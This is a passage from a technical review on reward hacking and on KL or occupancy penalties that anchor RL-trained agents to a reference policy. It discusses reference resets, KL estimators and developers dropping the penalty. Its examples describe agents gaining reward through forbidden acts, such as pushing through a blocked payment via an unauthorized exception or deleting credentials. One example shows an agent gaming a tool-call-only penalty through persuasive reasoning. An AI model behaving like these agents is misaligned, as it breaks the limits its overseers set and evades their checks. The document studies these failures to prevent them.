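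Occupancy penalties had a smaller advantage elsewhere. In the traffic environment, an ordinary KL penalty on actions was enough to remove the hack and outperform the reference policy. In the pandemic environment, occupancy penalties helped but achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The best result there, −10.24, came from a KL penalty that compared the states visited but not the actions taken.

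The KL penalty also worked in chat, where median true reward was 16.8 with it and 9.2 without, but results varied between runs. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models with the reference, the five KL runs won between 11.9% and 53.8% of comparisons. The range was this wide because one run had hacked the reward. The chi-squared runs won between 52.0% and 54.0%.

Choosing the weight is a problem for every version. In the traffic environment, cutting the weight of the KL penalty on actions from 0.00025 to 0.0001 lowered the true reward from −1.33 thousand to −45.7 thousand. The researchers used the true reward to pick the best weights, which a developer could not do.

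#### Estimating the distance

These environments have too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the log ratio of the two occupancy measures, and the training software turns that estimate into a penalty at each step.

Rare states are the hardest for this method. If the reference takes a forbidden act once in a million episodes, a few thousand sample episodes will almost certainly contain no example of it, so the discriminator has little evidence of whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a thousand. To keep training stable, the researchers capped the discriminator's penalty and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating chi-squared. A forbidden act that makes up less than 1% of the agent's steps could fall entirely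 within the discarded values.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that policies trained this way still entered states that the reference never visits. They attributed this to an undertrained discriminator, and training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem. Their error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The bound also averages over the reference's behavior, so states the reference rarely visits get almost no weight.

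Their alternative trains the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. This changes the penalty to

$$\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2},$$

where $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the rescaled proxy. The subtraction removes the part of the distance that lies in the direction of the proxy itself. The method had better worst-case results than the original, but it would do nothing about the blocked payment. If the only change is how often the money goes out, the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero.

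### Why chat hides the difference

A single-turn chatbot receives a prompt and writes one answer. Its policy does not affect which prompts arrive, so the prompt's probability cancels in the ratio of the two occupancy measures, leaving only the ratio of answer probabilities.

The distances also match if one treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the probability of reaching a state is the product of its token probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence over occupancy then equals the discounted sum of the per-token KL terms. They expect the two distances to differ when developers train agents over several turns or with tools.

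Whether the KL distance over outcomes differs from the KL distance over actions depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the agent's transcript, including tool outputs, only one history leads to each state, so the two distances are the same. They differ when the state is the condition of the files, accounts and services, because many different transcripts can lead to the same condition. Deleting a file from the shell and deleting it from Python then count as the same outcome.

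Grouping transcripts by outcome can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. If an agent's whole-episode KL from the reference is 2 nats, its KL measured over outcomes is at most 2 nats. Switching from actions to outcomes therefore doesn't by itself increase the penalty for a forbidden deletion, but it removes the penalty for harmless changes in wording and method, which lets a developer set a much tighter limit. This could help a lot in long episodes, where small changes in working style add up.

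### When no penalty weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether distance in outcomes can separate hacks from real improvements. They trained three policies in each of four small grid environments. The frozen policy learned in a version of the environment without the hack and then stopped learning. The hacking policy learned from the observed reward, and the intended policy learned from the true reward.

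They then scored each policy by its observed reward minus $\lambda$ times its occupancy distance from the frozen policy, and looked for any $\lambda$ that ranked the intended policy first. Suppose the frozen policy earns 10, the intended policy earns 14 at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 3. The intended policy beats the frozen one only if $\lambda$ is below 2 and the hacking one only if $\lambda$ is above 16, so no $\lambda$ ranks it first. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 12, any $\lambda$ between 1.6 and 2 would work.

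These are the shares of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed:

| Policy type and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

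A softmax policy chooses higher-valued actions more often, while an epsilon-greedy policy takes the highest-valued action except for 5% random exploration. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent earns 1 point per step for each diamond it delivers and loses 1 for each rock, but flipping a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. No run in this environment had a suitable weight. In Absent Supervisor, a forbidden shortcut costs the agent points only when a supervisor is present. A suitable weight existed in 40% to 100% of runs.

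The test is generous in allowing a different weight for every run. But it ranks three finished policies and does not train an agent with the penalty, so it could miss an intermediate policy that is both safe and useful. This may partly explain why Laidlaw and colleagues had good results with a similar tomato environment. Their reference was also an agent trained on the true reward with 10% random actions added, so the reference needed only a small correction.

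The inequalities apply beyond grid worlds. An improvement and a hack can be equally unusual under the reference policy, and if the hack earns more reward, a penalty that depends only on distance still leaves it with the higher score. In an office's records, for example, a new way to reach a second signatory and an unauthorized payment might both be rare.

Opryshko and colleagues propose screening individual experiences instead. They train one copy of the agent with a new experience and one without it, then score both copies with the reward estimates the agent has already learned. They discard the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower. The method came close to training on the true reward in all seven of their test tasks, including three simulated robots, but it needs initial data without hacks. It also targets misleading rewards, and deleting the credentials changes no reward,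 so the comparison would give no reason to discard an experience that includes the deletion.

### What a coding agent would need

A developer who wanted to penalize unusual effects would first need a reliable record of them, which evaluations already produce. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and used a fixed program to check each run's actions for unauthorized side effects. It found them in 15.2% of all runs and in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. The rate varied 4.7-fold between models that finished tasks about equally often. A real computer is harder to monitor, because messages and payments have effects outside it, and reading a secret doesn't change any files.

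The developer must then decide which outcomes count as the same. If every difference on the disk matters, two correct patches with different variable names are different outcomes, and the reference may never have produced either. If only the test results matter, the comparison won't detect the missing credentials. A workable description might record which kinds of files the agent changed, whether other copies of them exist and which outside services it contacted. Having to choose these categories removes part of the appeal of a reference policy, but the reference would still supply the normal rate for each one.

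An occupancy measure also depends on timing, because it weights each state by how long it lasts. If an agent deletes the credentials in its last step, the state in which they are missing gets almost no weight. Comparing the final states of episodes would avoid this.

A penalty on outcomes would also penalize finishing the task, because finishing is itself an effect. In the earlier tidy-up example, the reference finished safely in 59% of episodes, finished but deleted the credentials in 1%, and left trash behind in 40%. Compare two agents that always finish, one that deletes the credentials in 1.7% of episodes and one that does so in 10%. Over these three outcomes, their KL divergences from the reference are 0.51 and 0.61 nats, so most of the distance comes from finishing more often than the reference does. The square root of the chi-squared divergence separates the two agents better, at 0.82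 and 1.17.

The developer could instead compare outcomes only among finished episodes, so that the agent isn't penalized for finishing more often than the reference policy. But when the only way to finish is to break the rule, every finished episode of the reference policy breaks it too, so the penalty would not discourage the violation.

An older line of research needs no reference policy. *Small agents should know what their tools do* recounts that Krakovna and colleagues (2019) penalized agents for making states unreachable, and that Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) had agents learn which actions are reversible from the order in which observations occur. But deleting trash is as irreversible as deleting credentials, so a cleanup agent would need other information to tell the two apart. A reference policy learned from careful people might provide it.

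Nobody appears to have trained a tool-using language model in 2025 or 2026 with a penalty on how far its effects are from those of a reference policy. The language-model experiment by Liu, Sun and Zheng used the single-turn setting, where distance in outcomes and distance in actions are the same, and Opryshko and colleagues worked with grids and simulated robots. Most work on the side effects of language-model agents has measured them after training. *Small agents should know what their tools do* does study training, but none of its trained agents learned to ask which person the user meant when a contact's name was ambiguous.

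## Moving references and the cost to ability

Whether a brake measures actions or outcomes, it works only if the reference policy stays fixed and the penalty is strong enough to restrain the agent. A fixed reference can slow learning, so some developers replace it during training, and many drop the penalty altogether.

### Two limits that share a name

A KL term in a training recipe can penalize distance from a fixed original reference, which is the brake, or it can limit how far an update moves the policy from the version just before it. This limit is useful because training software usually collects a batch of attempts from one version of the policy and then takes several steps on that batch. If the policy moves too far during those steps, the scores no longer reflect the current policy, and training can become unstable.

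*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, combines two limits in one formula. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference policy, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability more than a set fraction above its value in the previous version of the model. DeepSeek also ignores below-average attempts that have become much less likely since the model produced them.

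*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch, so it had no reference policy and instead penalized KL from the snapshot that had generated the latest batch. Without that penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a single reward at the end, and its errors grew as training went on. This is a good reason to limit updates, but it doesn't show whether a fixed reference restrains an agent.

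A limit on each update doesn't restrain the agent for long by itself. If each update can make an act at most 20% more likely, 50 updates can make it about 9,100 times as likely, enough to raise its probability from 0.01% to 91%. DeepSeek-V3.2 went through thousands of training steps, far more than 50.

### Resetting the reference

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current trained policy and continues training from there. If every stage reaches its optimum, each one multiplies an episode's probability by the same exponential in its reward, so after $k$ stages

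$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{kR(y)/\beta}.$$

The result is the same as a single stage with a penalty of $\beta/k$, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also derives. Take the blocked grant payment, where only the forbidden exception earns the reward and the original reference uses it once in 10,000 episodes. A developer who trains at $\beta = 0.5$ and resets after each stage gets:

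| Stage | Agent uses the exception | KL from the latest reference, in nats | KL from the original reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.47 | 5.7 |

Five stages with a KL coefficient of 0.5 end exactly where one stage with a coefficient of 0.1 would. The software reports only the distance from the latest reference, and that distance never reaches half a nat. The five distances sum to 0.76 nats, about an eighth of the true distance from the original reference.

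Resetting the reference weakens a KL budget even faster. Suppose the budget is one nat per stage and the original reference policy takes the act in one in a million episodes. In the worst case, the agent can take the act in 9.5% of episodes after one stage, 68% after two and all of them after three, although always taking it is 13.8 nats from the original reference.

In practice, training stages stop short of their optimum, so the effect builds up more slowly. Song and Zhu, who refreshed the reference between rounds, measured a roughly threefold gap between the effective and the nominal $\beta$, which reflects this. With the same gap, bringing the exception to 69% would take about 15 stages at $\beta = 0.5$ instead of five, still few for a long training run.

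#### Why developers reset anyway

Resets can make a model better at its task. In *Gradient Regularization*, the researchers trained small models to summarize Reddit posts against a learned reward model, then had a larger model compare the summaries with reference ones. These are the rates at which the trained model's summaries won:

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
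|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A weaker effective penalty doesn't fully explain these gains. The researchers compared a run with resets at $\beta = 0.3$ with a fixed-reference run at 0.06, which should match after five stages. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. Lowering $\beta$ on a schedule while keeping the original reference captured only part of the benefit. Their explanation is that training past the point where the reward levels off moves the model into flatter regions, where the proxy is more accurate, and each reset then holds it there. The advantage disappeared on general requests, where a 3-billion-parameter model won 49.2% of comparisons with resets and 52.8% with a fixed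 reference.

A more accurate proxy would not help with the grant payment, because the completion check there is already reliable. Runs with the same completion score on a blocked task also break the rule equally often.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to prefer resets. They study REINFORCE, the algorithm GRPO builds on, in an example where the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Training can make that response exponentially rare while the average reward rises, because the model first learns to favor responses that are good but not the best. Recovering the best response then takes exponentially many steps.

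If a KL penalty toward the starting model is weak enough to let the model improve, it pulls the model back only after the best response has almost disappeared. For the model to get close to the best possible reward, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ has to be about as small as the remaining shortfall. If the best response earns only 0.01 more than the next best, $\beta = 0.1$ raises its odds against the next best by just 10%. Resetting the reference to the current model at each stage lets the penalty stay strong, which makes each stage easy to optimize, and the model still reaches the optimum over many stages. Huang and colleagues prove this for a simplified kind of policy that learns on top of fixed features.

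Resetting the reference is attractive for learning because the strength of the penalty no longer determines where training ends, but this also stops the penalty from acting as a brake. A reference can also move continuously, as the moving-average anchor does in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026). *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a repeatedly updated reference in a method that beat a popular variant of GRPO by up to six percentage points on competition mathematics.

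### What developers report

Many open-model developers no longer use a reference penalty when they train for reasoning and agent work. Xiaomi removed it for *MiMo* (2025), saying this "unleashes the full potential of the policy model" without harming stability. The Allen Institute for AI, which wanted less restricted updates, called removal "a common practice" in *Olmo 3* (2025) and found that training without the penalty did not lead to instability or over-optimization. *Olmo 3* also lists *GLM-4.5* (2025), a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University for agent work, reasoning and coding, among those trained without it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (May 2026), which describes a coding model, says that large open training systems "have converged on omitting this term".

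Some models are trained without the KL penalty for more practical reasons. NVIDIA removed it for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) to simplify the objective, and because training takes only one step per batch, there is little need to limit updates. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without the penalty because the two available GPUs could not hold both the policy and a reference model. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dropped the penalty so that the model could adapt more freely to the paper's answer format, and performance was comparable.

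None of these reasons concerns unauthorized means. The Olmo team's finding about over-optimization is reassuring about the rewards it used, but an agent that overreaches while finishing its tasks would not look over-optimized on a benchmark that scores only completion.

Some developers still use the penalty. *Agents-K1* (2026) kept a KL term toward the frozen initial policy, but its model was learning to extract names and relations from text, which leaves little room for overreach. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the more important case, because DeepSeek trained it on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

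However, a published formula can include a KL term even if the reference moved during training. Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's earlier models as examples of training with resets. They also show that the algorithms behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models, which fit changes in log probability to rewards, apply a KL penalty and implicitly reset its reference. *Gradient Regularization* counts Kimi among the models that kept the penalty for stability, which is compatible with resetting the reference.

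#### References that learn from trained agents

The reference can also drift because of the data it is trained on. DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of six areas, including agentic coding and search. The specialists then generated the examples used to train the final model before its own reinforcement learning began. A reference policy taken at that point has learned from agents trained on completion scores as well as from people. If a specialist picked up a habit of working around missing permissions, the examples could pass it on, and a penalty toward that reference would help preserve it.

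For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the combined reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities a teacher gives them. This keeps the student close to its teachers, but the teachers are again specialists trained with GRPO. *GLM-5* (2026) mentions that the GLM-4.5 team trained agents with repeated self-distillation, which has a similar effect if each round learns from the successes of the last.

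Closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper described subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, and *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the common practice mainly to that paper. But the system cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for current models rarely describe the training objective in this detail, so outsiders generally can't tell whether those companies use a fixed reference, a moving one or none.

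### How the estimate changes the brake

Even a developer who keeps a fixed reference may not get the penalty in the formula. Software has more than one way to estimate the divergence from samples. The simplest estimate, K1, is the log ratio of each sampled token. Another, K3, adds a correction that averages out to zero and makes the estimate less noisy:

$$\text{K1} = \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \text{K3} = \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1.$$

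The K1 and K3 estimates both have the right average value, but training follows the gradient of the penalty. Shah and colleagues compared the four combinations of estimate and placement. Subtracting K1 from the reward gave correct updates and stable training. Adding K1 to the loss exerted no pull toward the reference on average, and training was unstable. Subtracting K3 from the reward led to collapse. Adding K3 to the loss, GRPO's usual choice, trained stably but minimized KL in the wrong direction, with the policy and reference swapped.

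The analysis by Liu, Liu and colleagues makes the weakness of GRPO's choice easy to see. For any act, they calculate how hard the penalty pushes its probability back down, before multiplying by $\beta$:

| The act has become | Correct penalty | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as likely | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| a million times | 13.8 | 1.00 |

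For small changes the two pushes are close, which may be why the difference attracted so little attention. But the correct push keeps growing as an act's probability rises further above its original value, while the push from K3 in the loss can never exceed 1. The K3 push is almost the same whether an act has become ten times or a million times as likely.

DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects the estimate by multiplying K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy version that generated it. The push then grows with the log ratio again. DeepSeek made the change for stability, because the uncorrected estimate gives huge weight to tokens that the current policy has almost stopped using. The corrected penalty still treats each token separately. Opening a configuration folder adds no penalty for the improbable steps that usually follow. Subtracting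 the whole episode's K1 from the reward, by contrast, counts those steps against every choice that led to them.

Other designs weaken the brake on purpose. *CARE-RFT* (2026) uses a skewed KL that compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference. If the policy makes up a tenth of the mixture, the log ratio cannot exceed 2.3 nats, however unlikely the action is under the reference. The penalty for abandoning tokens that are likely under the reference has no such limit. This protects what the model already does well, but it does not guard against new behavior that is very rare under the reference.

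### What the penalty costs in ability

The penalty's measured effect on accuracy depends on how trustworthy the reward is. *Gradient Regularization* reports that, on grade-school math problems with answers checked by a program, a KL penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 72.9% to 72.4%. When a weak judge model gave the scores instead, the same kind of penalty prevented a collapse. Developers who train on tests and verified answers therefore give up some accuracy for protection that, judged by accuracy alone, they don't seem to need.

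Other results are mixed. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty had a relatively small effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising $\beta$ to 0.04 delayed a collapse in training but substantially lowered accuracy, because the model explored less and stayed too close to its starting point.

A weight of 0.04 is also far too weak to be a brake. If a developer properly subtracted the weighted KL penalty from a pass-or-fail reward, it would hold back only acts that the reference takes less than about once in 70 billion episodes. This comparison is rough because of where GRPO places the penalty, but it suggests that the weights developers find harmful to ability are still well below those that would restrain an agent on a blocked task.

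#### Reliability alone takes a lot of KL

The usual argument against staying close to the reference policy is that superhuman performance means doing things people rarely or never do. Making a rare good solution certain takes as much KL as making an equally rare forbidden act certain.

But the problem also arises in long tasks that require no superhuman ability. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the reference gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The reference then finishes about once in 38,000 attempts, and an agent that never makes a mistake is 10.5 nats away from it. If the only reward is for finishing, ideal training with a fixed reference produces an agent that succeeds more than half the time only if $\beta$ is below about 0.095. At that value, an agent facing the blocked grant payment would use the one-in-10,000 exception 79% of the time.

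A more careful reference helps a little. If the reference uses the exception once in a million episodes, $\beta = 0.095$ keeps the agent's rate at 3.6%, but the long job still succeeds only half the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.08 raises success on the long job to 88%, but it also raises the agent's use of the exception to 21%.

The conflict is much milder where the reference is already competent, and Huang and colleagues treat that case as the basic purpose of this kind of training. If the reference gives the best response one time in six, always giving it adds only 1.8 nats of KL divergence. DeepSeek used a screen much like the 1% filter that would approximate a ratio cap. After generating artificial agent tasks, it kept only those its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Like that filter, the screen should remove most blocked tasks, except those on which the model often breaks the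 rule.

### Braking only some actions

One reply to the ability argument is that an agent doesn't need the same freedom in every task. It could depart freely from the reference when solving equations but stay close to it when deleting files or sending payments. DeepSeek's use of a different KL penalty strength for each domain is a crude version of this, though DeepSeek chose those strengths for performance.

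*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by applying the penalty to different prompts from those used to teach the new task. The researchers trained a model on mathematics for 200 steps and then on chat. To try to keep it from forgetting mathematics during the chat stage, they also drew prompts from a store of 512 mathematics problems and, on those prompts alone, penalized the model for drifting from its mathematics-trained version.

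A developer could fill the store with blocked tasks instead, such as payments without a second signature and cleanups with an ambiguous file. The penalty would then act mainly where overreach is likely, and could be strong without slowing progress on ordinary work. The reference would have to behave well on those prompts, which a developer can check by sampling. The stored prompts would also have to resemble the situations where the agent later meets a blocked route, because the penalty would not restrain the agent in situations that the model treats as different.

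The penalty could also apply only to an agent's tool calls, though nobody appears to have published a test of this. If small changes in working style add up to 16 nats over a long episode and one token in 20 belongs to a command, the commands account for only 0.8 nats, so a developer could penalize them much more strongly and still leave room for those changes in style.

The weakness of this design is that an agent reasons in text before it acts. Suppose the reference uses the exception once in 10,000 episodes, but would use it 90% of the time after a paragraph arguing that the payment is urgent and the exception applies. An agent that learned to write that paragraph every time would incur about 9.1 nats in the reasoning, which the penalty ignores, and only about 0.1 nats in the command itself. To fix this, the software would have to compute the command's probability without the agent's reasoning,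 given only the instruction, the earlier commands and their results. A reference model that normally reasons before it acts might then give even legitimate commands a low probability, so the penalty would again discourage legitimate work as well as overreach.
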